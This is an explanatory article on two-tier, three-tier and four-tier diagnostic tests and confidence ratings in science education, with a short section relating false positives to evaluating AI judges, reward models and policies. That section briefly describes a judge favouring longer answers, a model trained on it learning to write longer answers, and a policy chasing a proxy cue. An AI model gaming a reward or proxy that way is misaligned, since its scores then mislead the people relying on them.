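# Two-tier diagnostic tests and confidence-weighted scoring, and their use on AI judges and policies

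## Why a correct answer is weak evidence of understanding

In a two-tier diagnostic test, a student answers a question and then gives the reason for the answer. Confidence-weighted scoring adds a rating of how sure the student is and deducts marks for confident errors. Two-tier tests entered science education in the 1980s because ordinary test scores gave teachers and researchers a poor picture of what students believed about forces, chemical bonds or genes. People who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) now have a similar problem, and the same tools may help them.

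The problem with ordinary scores is easiest to see in a single question. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) introduced a multiple-choice test of the same name on Newtonian mechanics, the basic physics of forces and motion. The test requires no equations, and the current version has 30 questions with five options each. In question 16, a car pushes a truck at constant speed. The student has to compare the forces the two vehicles exert on each other, and the correct answer is that they are equal.

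A student can arrive at that option in at least three ways. The correct way is to apply Newton's third law, which says that when two bodies push on each other, the forces are equal in size and opposite in direction, whatever the bodies weigh and however they are moving. Another way is to guess at random, which gives the right answer a fifth of the time. The third is to misapply Newton's first law, under which the forces on an object moving at constant speed balance out. The student concludes that the car's push and the truck's push balance each other, but they can't, because they act on different vehicles. Resistance from the road and the air balances the car's push on the truck. The mistake leads to the right option only because the speed is constant. If the car and truck were speeding up, the same reasoning would suggest that the car pushes harder, which is wrong.

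### How often the wrong reason gives the right option

This mistake is common. *A methodology for generating subquestions for the Force Concept Inventory* (Hull, Yasuda and Mae, 2024) singles out question 16 as the item that seems most prone to it. In an early set of interviews in Japan, 8 in 10 correct responses to that question came from misapplying the first law (Yasuda, Mae and colleagues, 2018, *Analyzing false positives of four questions in the Force Concept Inventory*).

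Yasuda and colleagues then measured the effect on a larger scale by giving the inventory to students at four Japanese universities, with short follow-up questions for four of the items. Question 16 had two follow-ups, one about the force with which the truck pushes back and one about the force that balances the car's push. If a student got question 16 right but missed either follow-up, the researchers counted the answer as correct without understanding. They had 1,110 usable responses. Among students who scored 15 out of 30 on the whole inventory, 55% got question 16 right but missed at least one follow-up.

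That figure is rough. The rule is strict, since a student who knows the third law well but gets the balancing force wrong counts as not understanding. Hull and colleagues concede that a wrong answer to a follow-up may be a slip. The rule can also err in the other direction, because a student can get both follow-ups right for bad reasons.

In an earlier survey of 524 students, reported in *Validating the Force Concept Inventory with Sub-Questions* (Yasuda and Taniguchi, 2017), a right answer was less informative after teaching, which is when teachers most want to rely on it. Among students who failed the follow-up questions, 52% of those who had studied the topic still got question 16 right, compared with 13% of those who had never studied it. The untaught students did worse than random guessing, presumably because the inventory's designers had based the wrong options on everyday beliefs,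 such as the belief that the heavier body pushes harder. Physics lessons may have replaced such beliefs with a half-understood first law, which leads to the right option. Some students may also have remembered the answer to a similar question.

Question 16 is a bad case, and most of the inventory seems to do better. On question 5, the comparison item in the 2018 study, only 11% of the students with 15 points were right without passing the follow-ups. Hull and colleagues went through ten interviews about four questions on a drifting rocket and judged that 3 of the 26 correct answers lacked understanding. Even so, a student with 15 points gets on average about 1.85 of them, or 12% of the score, without understanding from just the four items that Yasuda and colleagues checked, and 26 items remain unchecked. *Applying a resources framework to analysis of the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation*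 (Smith and Wittmann, 2007) also reports right answers for wrong reasons on another mechanics test, again especially on the third law.

### Misconceptions, gaps and slips

Four terms distinguish these cases. A *misconception* is a firmly held idea that conflicts with the accepted account; many papers prefer "alternative conception". *Lack of knowledge* means not knowing and being unsure. A *false positive* is a right answer given for a wrong reason, and a *false negative* is a wrong answer given with a right reason.

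| What the student brings | If the answer is right | If the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound understanding | Right answer for the right reason | False negative, usually a slip or a misreading |
| A misconception | False positive | An error that exposes the misconception |
| Lack of knowledge | A lucky guess | An unlucky guess, easy to mistake for a misconception |

Physics educators often count lucky guesses as false positives too, since they aren't based on sound reasoning, and the figures from the Japanese surveys include lucky guesses.

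The interviews in Hull and colleagues include an example of each kind of mismatch. One student picked the correct path for a rocket in outer space but admitted to being unable to imagine the situation, saying, "Somehow, I just think this is the answer." Another chose the correct path for the rocket after its engine stops, but thought a forward force was still acting on it, an old and very common belief about anything that moves. A third understood the physics but answered incorrectly because two of the drawn paths looked too much alike.

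Wrong answers can also mislead. *New Diagnostic Test Measures Misconceptions*, from the North American Association for Environmental Education, gives the example of someone who selects the statement that ozone-layer depletion causes global warming. The person may hold that misconception or may just have guessed badly.

False positives are more common than false negatives on the Force Concept Inventory. For the 1992 paper, Swackhamer interviewed 20 high-school students about their choices on the inventory. Students who had the relevant Newtonian concept rarely chose a non-Newtonian option (a false negative), but Newtonian choices for non-Newtonian reasons (false positives) were "fairly common". Hestenes and colleagues therefore advised teachers to treat a score as an upper bound on a student's understanding, except perhaps for scores above 80%. In *Interpreting the Force Concept Inventory*,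 Hestenes and Halloun (1995) defined both terms, put the chance of a false negative below 10%, and concluded that one right answer is much less informative than one wrong answer.

A rough calculation for question 16 shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that 100 of 200 students who have studied the topic understand it. Suppose also that 90% of those who understand answer correctly, in line with Hestenes and Halloun's estimate, and that 52% of the others do, as in the 2013 data of Yasuda and Taniguchi. Then 142 students are right, and 90 of them understand, so a right answer raises the chance that a student understands from 50% to 63%. Of the 58 who are wrong, only 10 understand, so a wrong answer lowers the chance to 17%. If blind guessing were the only other way to be right, a right answer would raise the chance of understanding to 82%. The right answer is therefore weak evidence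 mostly because a wrong idea can also lead to it, and much less because students guess luckily.

Asking more questions helps, as long as the wrong idea leads to a wrong answer on some of them. Hestenes and Halloun defended their test on these grounds, arguing that it probes each concept in several settings, so a student with a false positive on one question is likely to get another wrong. But this protection is only partial. *Multiple Choice Concept Tests*, a dissertation chapter on physics teaching, describes Steinberg and Sabella's small 1997 comparison of inventory questions with written exam problems. Of the students who got at least three of the inventory's four third-law questions right, 65% could identify and compare the matching pair of forces in an exam problem.

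The same comparison also complicates the whole scheme. On an exam problem about a ball riding down on a platform at constant speed, 90% of the students handled the forces correctly. Only 54% correctly answered the inventory's question about an elevator at constant speed, which is physically the same situation. False negatives may be more common than Hestenes and Halloun believed. Or many students may have no single settled idea about force, and use the right one in an exam and an everyday one when the question is in everyday language. In that case, whether a student understands has no yes-or-no answer, and a diagnosis holds only for the kind of question used to make it.

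### Different remedies, and too little time for interviews

Distinguishing a lack of knowledge from a misconception matters mainly because a teacher should respond to them differently. A student who lacks knowledge needs to learn the material, while a student with a misconception has usually heard it already and fitted it into a conflicting view. Hestenes and colleagues found that just telling students about their misconceptions has very little effect, and that students give one up only when they have something better to replace it, which takes planned discussion. The belief that the stronger or heavier body exerts the greater force is especially durable, and the researchers still found it in some physics graduate students.

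After a false negative, the student may need to read more carefully or the test's author may need to redraw a figure, but the student doesn't need to be taught more physics. False positives are harder to deal with because the student gets the mark and nobody sees a problem. It helps to ask another question on which the wrong reason gives a wrong answer, such as the one where the car and truck are speeding up.

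Interviews are the best way to separate the cases, since the interviewer can keep asking until the reasoning is clear, but they are slow. The interviews behind the Japanese follow-up questions took one or two hours per student, so interviewing all 1,110 students in the later survey would have taken more than a thousand hours. A whole class can take the inventory in one lesson. Kaltakci Gurel, Eryılmaz and McDermott (2015) add in *A Review and Comparison of Diagnostic Instruments to Identify Students’ Misconceptions* that interviewers need training, that their expectations can bias the findings, and that the records take a lot of work to analyse.

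Hestenes and colleagues partly answered this by arguing that the misconceptions are universal, so a teacher who has learned about them from a few interviews need not interview every class. That may be enough for planning a course, but the teacher still would not know which students hold which misconception, or which right answers to trust.

Despite the effort involved, researchers have relied on interviews more than on any other method. Kaltakci Gurel and colleagues reviewed 273 studies of science misconceptions from 1980 to 2014. Interviews appeared in 53% of the studies, open-ended written tests in 34% and ordinary multiple-choice tests in 32%. Tiered tests, which are meant to provide some of what an interview does with the effort of a written test, were less common. Two-tier tests appeared in 9% of the studies. Only 3% used three-tier tests, which add a confidence rating, and 1% used four-tier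 tests, which take separate ratings for the answer and the reason. The figures total more than 100% because 58% of the studies combined methods, often using interviews to find the wrong ideas and a written test to see how widespread they were.

### The same question about AI models

A *language model* is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. An AI model acts as a *judge* when it grades or compares the outputs of other models or people. A *reward model* is a judge whose scores developers use to train another model. In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the model that chooses actions and learns from the rewards for them.

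Developers often summarise how well these models work in a single number: the share of exam questions a language model gets right, the share of a judge's verdicts that match those of human experts, or the share of attempts in which a policy reaches its goal. None of these numbers shows how the model produced its results. The exam questions may have been in the language model's training text, for example. Similarly, Hull and colleagues report that several students who were otherwise doing rather poorly in an online physics course answered all 30 inventory questions correctly, and the researchers connect such cases with leaked answers.

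A judge that picks between two answers at random will be right half the time. A judge that prefers longer answers will be right whenever the better answer is also the longer one, just as a student who misapplies the first law gets the right answer whenever the speed is constant. The same preference does more harm in a reward model, because the model being trained learns to write longer answers. A policy that always reaches a door may have learned to head for the green lamp above it, and its success rate would then fall if someone moved the lamp.

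## Asking for the reason: how two-tier items are built and scored

A written test can do part of an interviewer's work by asking students to justify their answers. Treagust and Chandrasegaran, in *Assessment of students' conceptual understandings in science*, trace two-tier tests to a 1971 proposal by Tamir in the *Journal of Biological Education*. Tamir suggested building multiple-choice questions around known student misconceptions and asking students to justify their choices. By 1989 Tamir had found these justifications to be a sensitive way to assess meaningful learning. Kaltakci Gurel and colleagues describe a 1990 study in which students who chose the correct option could not always justify it.

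Someone has to read and judge every written justification, and many students dislike writing in full sentences. In 1988, Treagust, a science educator at Curtin University in Australia, published a method that avoids both problems. The test's author collects explanations from one group of students and turns them into a second list of options, so later test-takers only have to pick one.

### From students' explanations to a list of options

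The method has three stages. In the first, the author writes down what students should know about the topic as short statements and draws a concept map, a diagram of how the concepts in the statements relate to each other. For a test on chemical bonding, one statement might be that ions with opposite charges attract each other strongly. Every statement must fit on the map, which gives the author a chance to notice gaps and contradictions before writing any questions.

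In the second stage, the author looks for students' wrong ideas about the topic. Some are in published research. To find the rest, the author asks students who have studied the topic to answer open questions, gives them multiple-choice questions with a blank space for the reason, and interviews some of them.

In the third stage the author writes the items. The answer tier usually has two to four options and the reason tier usually has four. One reason is correct, and the others are wrong reasons that students gave earlier. The author then tries out a draft and revises it. A specification grid, a table that matches the items to the statements and the concept map, helps check that the test covers the topic fairly.

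The search for wrong ideas probably matters most. An author who invented wrong reasons might include some that no student believes, and students could then find the right one by elimination. The search is also slow. *The development of a two-tier multiple-choice diagnostic instrument* describes a four-year study with 787 students that produced a test of only 15 items. But once a test exists, a teacher can mark it as quickly as any other multiple-choice test. Researchers in Taiwan have given two-tier tests to random national samples of students. Treagust and Chandrasegaran expect results from such samples to make it harder for teachers to dismiss a misconception as occurring only in other people's classes.

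### The magnesium oxide item

In *Evaluating students' understanding of chemical bonding*, Tan and Treagust (1999) describe a test for 14- to 16-year-olds, which they gave to 119 chemistry students. An earlier bonding test that Treagust wrote with Peterson and Garnett for older students was too hard for this age group, so Tan and Treagust made the answer tier easy and left the difficulty in the reason tier.

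In one item, students have to decide whether it is true or false that the compound of magnesium and oxygen can serve as a heat-resistant lining for furnaces. They then choose one of four reasons:

- A: the lattice of magnesium oxide (the regular arrangement of its particles) resembles that of silicon.
- B: the covalent bonds between the magnesium and oxygen atoms are strong.
- C: the forces between magnesium oxide molecules are weak.
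- D: there are strong ionic forces between the ions in the lattice.

The correct pair is "true" and D. Magnesium atoms give electrons to oxygen atoms, forming oppositely charged ions. The ions attract each other strongly throughout the solid, so it melts only at a very high temperature. In a covalent bond, atoms share electrons instead. C is wrong because magnesium oxide has no separate molecules.

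There are eight possible pairs, and most of them suggest something different about the student.

| Answer and reason | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| True, strong ionic forces (D) | The student understands why the compound resists heat |
| True, strong covalent bonds (B) | False positive: the student knows that strong bonds resist heat but has the wrong kind of bond |
| True, lattice like silicon's (A) | False positive, perhaps from a memory that silicon also has a high melting point |
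| True, weak forces between molecules (C) | A guess or a misreading, since weak forces would make the compound melt easily |
| False, weak forces between molecules (C) | A misconception applied consistently: the compound consists of molecules and so melts easily |
| False, strong ionic forces (D) | False negative, or the student knows the bonding but doesn't connect it with heat |
| False, strong covalent bonds (B) | The wrong kind of bond, and no connection between strong bonds and heat |
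| False, lattice like silicon's (A) | Hard to interpret, and quite possibly a guess |

None of these explanations is certain, because a student could produce any of the pairs by guessing. But a pair is still more informative than the answer alone. With an ordinary true-or-false question, a teacher would mark all the students in the first four rows correct.

Even a student who chooses the correct pair may not understand the reason. D is the only reason that mentions ions, so a student who has memorised that magnesium oxide is ionic can choose it without knowing how ionic forces relate to heat.

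### Guessing odds and two ways of scoring

Treagust gives credit only when both the answer and the reason are right, a rule called pair scoring. With four options in each tier, a student who guesses blindly gets the answer right 1/4 of the time but both parts right only 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the time. The magnesium oxide item has only two answer options, which doubles the chance of guessing both parts to 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8.

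Most students don't guess blindly, though. A student who already has the right answer, whether from memory or from a wrong idea, has to guess only the reason and will be right one time in four.

The earlier calculation about the car and the truck shows how much pair scoring can still help. In it, 90 students were right and understood the physics, and 52 were right without understanding it. Suppose the question also had a reason tier with four options, 90% of the 90 chose the right reason, and the 52 guessed. Then 81 students who understand and 13 who don't would get both parts right. A right pair would raise the chance that a student understands to 86%, whereas a right answer alone raises it only to 63%. But 19 of the 100 students who understand would get no credit, up from 10.

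The main alternative is to score the tiers separately, with one point for the answer and one for the reason. Xiao, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Multilevel Rasch modeling of two-tier multiple choice test*, describe the information lost under each method. Pair scoring does not distinguish the stages between ignorance and understanding. On the magnesium oxide item, a student who chooses "true" and strong covalent bonds gets zero, as does a student who chooses "false" and weak forces between molecules, although only the first has grasped that strong bonds resist heat.

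Separate scoring gives "true" with covalent bonds the same partial credit as "false" with ionic forces, so the total doesn't show whether a student knows the fact without the reason or the reason without the fact. Separate scoring also rewards guessing more than pair scoring does. A student who guesses blindly on the magnesium oxide item gets on average 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 of a point out of 2, or about 38% of the marks, compared with 12.5% under pair scoring.

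Xiao and colleagues compared several scoring methods on the Lawson classroom test of scientific reasoning, a popular two-tier test, using data from four very different populations. They used Rasch analysis, which in its simplest form models the chance of a right response as 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is the student's ability and b is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is one half. A scoring method fits well if the students' scores follow the model.

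Which method fitted best depended on the population and the design of the items. Xiao and colleagues therefore suggest a three-step procedure for combining methods to suit the test and population, and these combinations gave the most reliable fit. They also confirmed earlier findings that giving the right explanation is harder than knowing the answer. This supports treating a right answer with a wrong reason as a step towards understanding, at least on some items. But a good fit shows only that the scores form a consistent scale, and a student who has memorised the word "ionic" can still fit the model well.

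The choice between scoring methods matters less for diagnosis than for grading. A teacher deciding what to teach next can ignore the total score and count how many students chose each pair of answer and reason.

### Eighteen misconceptions in one chemistry topic

The largest example from Treagust's own work, reported in *Diagnostic assessment in science as a means to improving teaching*, used such counts. It was a 19-item test of qualitative analysis, the school-laboratory routine for finding out which ions a substance contains. Students add reagents to the substance or heat it, and watch for gases and precipitates (solids that form in a solution). The test was given to 915 Year 10 students who had already learned the theory and done at least ten practical sessions. The researchers found 18 misconceptions that each occurred in at least 10% of the students.

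The most common misconception that Treagust lists, held by 29% of students, concerns a precipitate that disappears when the student adds more reagent. These students thought the extra liquid gave the solid more space to dissolve, but the extra reagent reacts with the solid to form a soluble substance. Another 25% thought a precipitate forms because a more reactive ion displaces a less reactive one. That is roughly what happens when a reactive metal displaces another metal from a compound, but here the ions only recombine, and the insoluble combination forms a solid.

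A further 26% believed that ionic compounds don't decompose on heating because their bonds are strong. This is close to the correct reason for the magnesium oxide item. Some students may have learned that reason correctly and then applied it too widely, to compounds such as carbonates, many of which do decompose when heated. If so, a student could pass an item on one topic with an idea that leads to errors on the next.

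The reason tier can also suggest where a misconception comes from. When students add ammonia solution to copper sulfate solution, copper hydroxide precipitates. About 13% of the students thought this was an oxidation-reduction reaction. Treagust suggests that they used an old definition, in which oxidation means gaining oxygen and reduction means losing it. By that definition, ammonia seems to gain oxygen as it becomes ammonium sulfate, and copper sulfate seems to lose oxygen as it becomes copper hydroxide. Chemistry courses commonly include at least three models of oxidation and reduction, so Treagust proposes that teachers clarify which model applies.

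These students could presumably follow the laboratory routine without understanding it. *Students’ understanding of acid, base and salt reactions in qualitative analysis* (Tan, Goh and colleagues, 2003) concluded from the test that the usual way of teaching the topic might be ineffective. More schooling doesn't seem to solve the problem. *A cross-age study on the understanding of the reactions* (Tan, Goh and colleagues, 2002) also tested junior college students and graduates training to be teachers, and found that many participants had little understanding of the reactions.

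The figure of 18 depends on the 10% threshold. If every student guessed on an item with four options in each tier, about 6% would choose any particular wrong pair, so the threshold gives some protection against guessing. On an item with a true-or-false answer tier and four reasons, 12.5% would choose each pair, and the threshold would be too low. A more serious problem is that students who pick a listed reason may not hold that idea.

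### Matching the reason to the answer

Griffard and Wandersee raised this doubt in 2001. They asked six college students to think aloud while answering four two-tier items on photosynthesis, which Haslam and Treagust had written in 1987. *Comparing two types of diagnostic items to evaluate understanding* (Chu, Chandrasegaran and Treagust, 2018) reports that none of the six used the reason tier to explain their answer. They treated it as a separate multiple-choice question and picked the option that followed logically from the answer they had given. Griffard and Wandersee concluded that the items measured test-taking skill more than knowledge of photosynthesis. They also thought that the test's wording might have caused some mistakes.

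An item about lead iodide, which Treagust and Chandrasegaran present as typical, shows how much harm this strategy can do. Mixing solutions of lead nitrate and potassium iodide produces solid lead iodide. The student chooses one of three equations for the reaction and then one of three reasons. The correct equation contains only the lead and iodide ions, and the correct reason is that the potassium and nitrate ions remain unchanged. One wrong equation shows potassium nitrate forming, and one wrong reason is that the reaction produces it. The other wrong equation includes all the ions, and the other wrong reason is that the equation has to include them.

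Each equation thus has exactly one matching reason. Two blind guesses would produce the right pair 1/9 of the time. A student who guesses the equation and then looks for the matching reason will be right 1/3 of the time, as often as on an ordinary question with three options, so the reason tier doesn't make guessing any harder for this student. The magnesium oxide item is harder to guess this way because A, B and D all go with "true". A student who guesses "true" and rejects only C still has three reasons to choose from, so the chance of a right pair is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

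Chu and colleagues reply that Haslam and Treagust wrote the photosynthesis items for secondary schools, while the six students were preparing for medical school and most were high achievers. This may explain why the listed reasons didn't match what the students were thinking, but not why they treated the reason tier as a separate question, which younger students could also do. But six people and four items can show only that the strategy exists, not how common it is. Choosing a reason that fits the answer also takes some understanding when the fit isn't obvious.

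Other critics worry about the list of reasons itself. Kaltakci Gurel and colleagues report that Tamir warned in 1989 that listed reasons could give students clues they wouldn't have in an interview or an open-ended test. They also cite Chang and colleagues (2007), who warned that students may be attracted to a partly correct reason, form a view from the options listed, or pick an option arbitrarily.

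### Listed and written reasons compared

Chu and colleagues tested some of these worries with students of the intended age. They gave 18 questions on heat and temperature to 13- and 14-year-olds at one school in Singapore. A group of 173 students had to write a reason for each answer, and a group of 143 had to pick a reason from a list. The answer tier was the same for everyone, and the two groups had done similarly well in the exam at the end of primary school. Both versions used pair scoring.

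| Idea behind the question | Answer right (written / listed reasons) | Answer and reason right (written / listed reasons) |
|---|---|---|
| The boiling point of water depends on the outside pressure | 24% / 52% | 0% / 25% |
| The boiling point of a liquid rises with pressure | 49% / 76% | 0% / 10% |
| Ice and water in contact are at the temperature of the melting ice | 26% / 22% | 16% / 8% |
| Heat passes from a hotter body to a colder one (one of three such questions) | 68% / 70% | 3% / 4% |
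| The stick and the ice of a popsicle reach the same temperature in a freezer | 20% / 15% | 11% / 5% |
| Average of all 18 questions | 27% / 36% | 6% / 11% |

Most students with a right answer could not give the right reason, whether they had to write it or pick it from a list. On the question about heat passing to a colder body, about 70% of students in each group had the right answer, but only 3 or 4% also had the right reason. Some of the gap may be due to language. About 70% of the students interviewed afterwards complained that the questions and options were very different from those in their exams and that the wording was unfamiliar.

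The groups differed by more than chance would easily explain on 9 of the 18 questions. Students given listed reasons did better on seven of these, including all five about boiling. Chu and colleagues concluded that listed reasons may be more suitable for this age group because they helped students show what they understood.

But the results also support the critics. On the question about outside pressure, 52% of the students with listed reasons got the answer right, compared with 24% of those who had to write their own, although the answer tier was identical. The list seems to have helped students with the answer as well as the reason. In interviews with 16 students who had used the list, half said they looked at the reasons for ideas when they didn't know what the answer tier required. A computer-based test could prevent this by showing the reasons only after the student has committed to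 an answer.

Some of the extra credit probably does reflect knowledge that students couldn't put into words. The lists had five or six reasons. If the 52% who answered the outside-pressure question correctly had picked a reason at random, about 9 or 10% of the whole group would have had both parts right, but 25% did. On the question about rising pressure, random picking would have given 13 to 15%, and only 10% had both parts right, so luck alone could explain the advantage over writing on that question.

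Written reasons have faults too. In the boiling questions, about a quarter of the explanations were useless because students repeated the question or wrote something irrelevant. Scores also depend on how strict the marker is. The popsicle question involves thermal equilibrium, the state in which heat no longer flows between two bodies. No student gave the full explanation the researchers wanted, so the 11% who got credit must have given partial ones, such as that the stick and the ice had gone into the freezer together.

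The format made an even greater difference to the misconceptions. On the question about ice and water, 5% of the students who wrote their own reasons expressed the idea that cold can pass from one body to another, while 38% of those given listed reasons chose it. The idea that the water must be warmer than the ice appeared among 10% of the first group and 27% of the second. The idea that heat gained by the water or ice brings it above 0 °C was about equally common in both groups, at 19% and 18%.

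The percentage may have jumped from 5% to 38% because many students already believed that cold moves but hadn't thought to write it down, or because the list put the idea into their heads. Chu and colleagues' results can't separate these explanations, and both are probably true to some extent. The percentages from the qualitative analysis test need the same caution. It is safer to say that 29% of the students accepted the idea about extra space when they saw it than that 29% would have thought of it themselves.

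Some researchers have added a blank option to the reason tier, where students can write a reason that isn't listed. Kaltakci Gurel and colleagues cite five works that did this, including three-tier tests by Eryılmaz and by Peşman and Eryılmaz. The blank should help students like the six in Griffard and Wandersee's study, whose reasoning may not have been among the options. It does little to stop students from picking up clues from the listed reasons, because they still read those first. Students who dislike writing may also ignore the blank and tick the listed reason that seems closest.

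### Follow-up questions instead of reasons

Another way to avoid listed reasons is to test each piece of knowledge that the answer requires. Yasuda and colleagues did this with the follow-up questions in their study of the Force Concept Inventory. In question 7, a steel ball swings in a circle on a string, the string breaks, and the student has to choose the path the ball will take. In earlier interviews, some students had chosen the right path because they thought a force was still acting on the ball in the direction of its motion.

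In the follow-ups, the student gives the direction of the force on the ball just after the string breaks, and then the direction of its velocity. Each follow-up offers eight directions and a ninth option for a quantity that is zero or not horizontal. A student who believes in a forward force will get the path and the velocity right but the force wrong. A student who guesses blindly has a 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81 chance of getting both follow-ups right. No option sounds like a textbook explanation, so the student has less to recognise.

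The researchers also tried to keep the follow-ups from giving hints. They put the follow-ups for question 7 and two other questions after the whole inventory, put those for question 5 before the inventory, and told students not to return to earlier questions.

Among students who scored 15 out of 30 on the inventory, 62% chose the right path in question 7 but missed at least one follow-up. The figure was 57% for question 6, which is similar, and both are higher than the 55% for the question about the car and the truck. False positives were much less of a problem among the best students. False positives on the four questions with follow-ups made up about 16% of a score of 10 and only about 2% of a perfect score.

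Hull, Yasuda and colleagues, in *Towards quantification of the FCI's validity*, used data from 500 students to estimate false positives on the other 26 questions, which had no follow-ups, and found that the true score can be less than half the raw score. This estimate is much less secure than the figures for single questions because it assumes that question 5 is a good guide to those 26.

Writing good follow-ups takes the same kind of work as writing a reason tier. Hull and colleagues started from what students had said in interviews and tried not to add ideas of their own. One student argued that a car and a truck push equally on each other because they are joined and moving at the same speed, so the researchers wrote a follow-up about a collision between bodies moving at different speeds. Making the faster body heavier too might have caught more errors, but they decided against it because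 the student hadn't mentioned mass.

Interviews don't always provide enough material. In the ten interviews that Hull and colleagues reviewed, two of the four rocket questions produced no false positives or false negatives. For such questions they used the inventory's tables of the concepts and misconceptions behind each question, and the explanations of students who had reasoned correctly. People who write two-tier tests have the same difficulty, since a wrong reason that nobody mentions in the interviews or the literature won't appear among the options.

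Follow-ups also make a test longer. Yasuda and colleagues needed ten follow-ups for four questions. At that rate the whole inventory would need about 75, while a reason tier would add only 30 choices. A student who misses a follow-up may have a firm wrong idea or no idea, and the same is true of a student who picks a wrong reason.

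## Asking how sure: confidence ratings and four-tier tests

A student with a firm wrong idea should feel surer of a wrong answer than a student who has no idea. Hasan, Bagayoko and Kelley (1999) turned this expectation into a simple method for physics teachers, the Certainty of Response Index. After each multiple-choice answer, the student rates their certainty from 0 (a total guess) to 5 (certain). A 2 means "not sure" and a 3 means "sure", so any rating above 2.5 counts as high.

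| | Low rating | High rating |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Lack of knowledge (a lucky guess) | Sound knowledge |
| Wrong answer | Lack of knowledge | Misconception |

The wrong options in Hasan's test came from known misconceptions, so a confident error also suggests which misconception the student holds. For a whole class, the teacher averages the ratings separately for right and wrong answers. When few students get a question right, the class probably shares a misconception if the others are confident, but still needs to learn the material if nobody is.

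The method works only if students with a misconception feel sure and students who lack knowledge notice that they lack it. It also can't detect false positives, because a student who is confidently right for a wrong reason is put in the same cell as a student who understands.

### Three tiers and four

Adding a confidence rating to a two-tier item reduces false positives. In a three-tier test, the student gives an answer, a reason and one confidence rating that covers both. Students who are sure get credit for understanding if their answer and reason are both right, and count as having a misconception if both are wrong.

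Confidence ratings can change the results a great deal. Arslan, Cigdemoglu and Moseley gave a three-tier test about the atmosphere to 256 trainee teachers in the United States. According to the environmental education association NAAEE, 56% gave an answer that blamed global warming on the loss of ozone, 40% also chose a matching reason, and 18% did both and were confident. More than half of the trainees who chose both the wrong answer and the wrong reason were therefore not confident.

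But a single confidence rating for both the answer and the reason is ambiguous. A student who is sure that magnesium oxide can line a furnace but guesses the reason could honestly tick either "sure" or "not sure". If the guess is right and the student ticks "sure", the teacher will wrongly conclude that the student understands. Kaltakci Gurel and colleagues conclude that three-tier tests underestimate lack of knowledge and overestimate understanding and misconceptions.

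A four-tier test has two ratings, one for the answer and one for the reason. There are 16 possible results:

| Answer | Reason | Sure of both | Sure of the answer only | Sure of the reason only | Sure of neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Sound conception | Lack of knowledge | Lack of knowledge | Lack of knowledge |
| Right | Wrong | False positive | Lack of knowledge | Lack of knowledge | Lack of knowledge |
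| Wrong | Right | False negative | Lack of knowledge | Lack of knowledge | Lack of knowledge |
| Wrong | Wrong | Misconception | Lack of knowledge | Lack of knowledge | Lack of knowledge |

Kaltakci Gurel and colleagues allow for rare exceptions in the "sure of both" column. A right answer with a wrong reason occasionally indicates a misconception, and a wrong answer with a wrong reason is occasionally just a mistake.

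The rule is strict, because any doubt leads to a diagnosis of "lack of knowledge". This group includes the cautious student who understands the topic but hesitates over the wording of the reason, the student who guessed everything, and the student who firmly believes a wrong answer but can't say why. The table should produce fewer false diagnoses of misconception than a three-tier test does, but it will group together some students who need quite different help.

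Researchers also don't all apply the same rule. Versteeg, Wijnen-Meijer and Steendijk (2019), in *Informing the uninformed*, gave four four-tier questions on the heart and circulation to 81 biomedical students in the Netherlands. One question asks whether a red blood cell gets through the lungs faster than through the rest of the body. It does, because the same amount of blood flows through both each minute and the lungs hold less of it. Some of the wrong reasons are true but don't explain the answer, such as that the flow is the same in both. About 76% of the students got the answer right, and 29% got both the answer and the reason right.

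Versteeg and colleagues classified 10.4% of all responses as misconceptions when they looked only at answers and their confidence ratings. The figure rose to 28.7% when they included the reasons, whereas including them lowered the figure in Arslan's test. The increase comes mainly from students who answered correctly but were confidently wrong about the reason. Versteeg and colleagues count these responses as misconceptions, but in the four-tier table they are false positives. Percentages from different tests are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same rule for counting misconceptions.

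### Thirty misconceptions about acids and bases

*On the prevalence of alternative conceptions on acid–base chemistry among secondary students* (Hoe and Subramaniam, 2015) describes a 25-item four-tier test given to 15- and 16-year-olds in Singapore. The students had learned the topic at least two months earlier and had at least a week to revise. Confidence ratings ran from 1 (just guessing) to 6 (absolutely confident).

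Such a test is laborious, since 25 items require 100 responses. Of the 141 students, 49 left at least one response blank, and Hoe and Subramaniam analysed only the 92 complete scripts. Excluding the incomplete scripts probably made little difference, because average scores were nearly the same when they included all but the two least complete. They also dropped one faulty item.

On average, 30% of the students got the answer to an item right, 26% got the reason right and 16% got both right. Blind guessing among four or five options would produce 20 to 25% right answers, so the students did only a little better than that. Hoe and Subramaniam then used five measures to compare the ratings with the results:

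| Measure | Calculation | Average for answer and reason together |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | Average of all ratings | 3.53 |
| Confidence when right | Average rating from students with the right pair | 3.64 |
| Confidence when wrong | Average rating from the other students | 3.48 |
| Confidence accuracy quotient | (Confidence when right − confidence when wrong) ÷ standard deviation of the ratings | 0.16 |
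| Confidence bias | (Mean confidence − 1) ÷ 5 − proportion of right pairs | 0.34 |

The quotient measures how well students can tell what they know from what they don't. Their quotient was 0.16, which means they could hardly tell. For the answers alone it was −0.03, so students were very slightly more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

This result is hard to interpret. If the class has many misconceptions, students should be confident in their wrong answers, and Hasan's table would lead us to expect a quotient near zero. But the quotient would also be near zero if students ticked their ratings carelessly.

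Confidence bias, a measure of overconfidence, was positive on every item, ranging from 0.12 to 0.56. Its exact size means little, because the formula converts a rating of 3.5 into a 50% chance of being right, and the scale doesn't define 3.5 that way. Still, the students got only 16% of the pairs right, so they would have had to choose much lower ratings to avoid looking overconfident.

### Spurious, moderate and strong misconceptions

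Hoe and Subramaniam graded the misconceptions using a scheme that Caleon and Subramaniam published in 2010. A wrong pair of answer and reason is *significant* if at least 10% of students choose it. It is *spurious* if those students' average confidence is 3.5 or below, in which case guessing or lack of knowledge is the more likely explanation. It is *genuine* if the average is above 3.5. Genuine misconceptions are *moderate* below 4.0 and *strong* at 4.0 or above.

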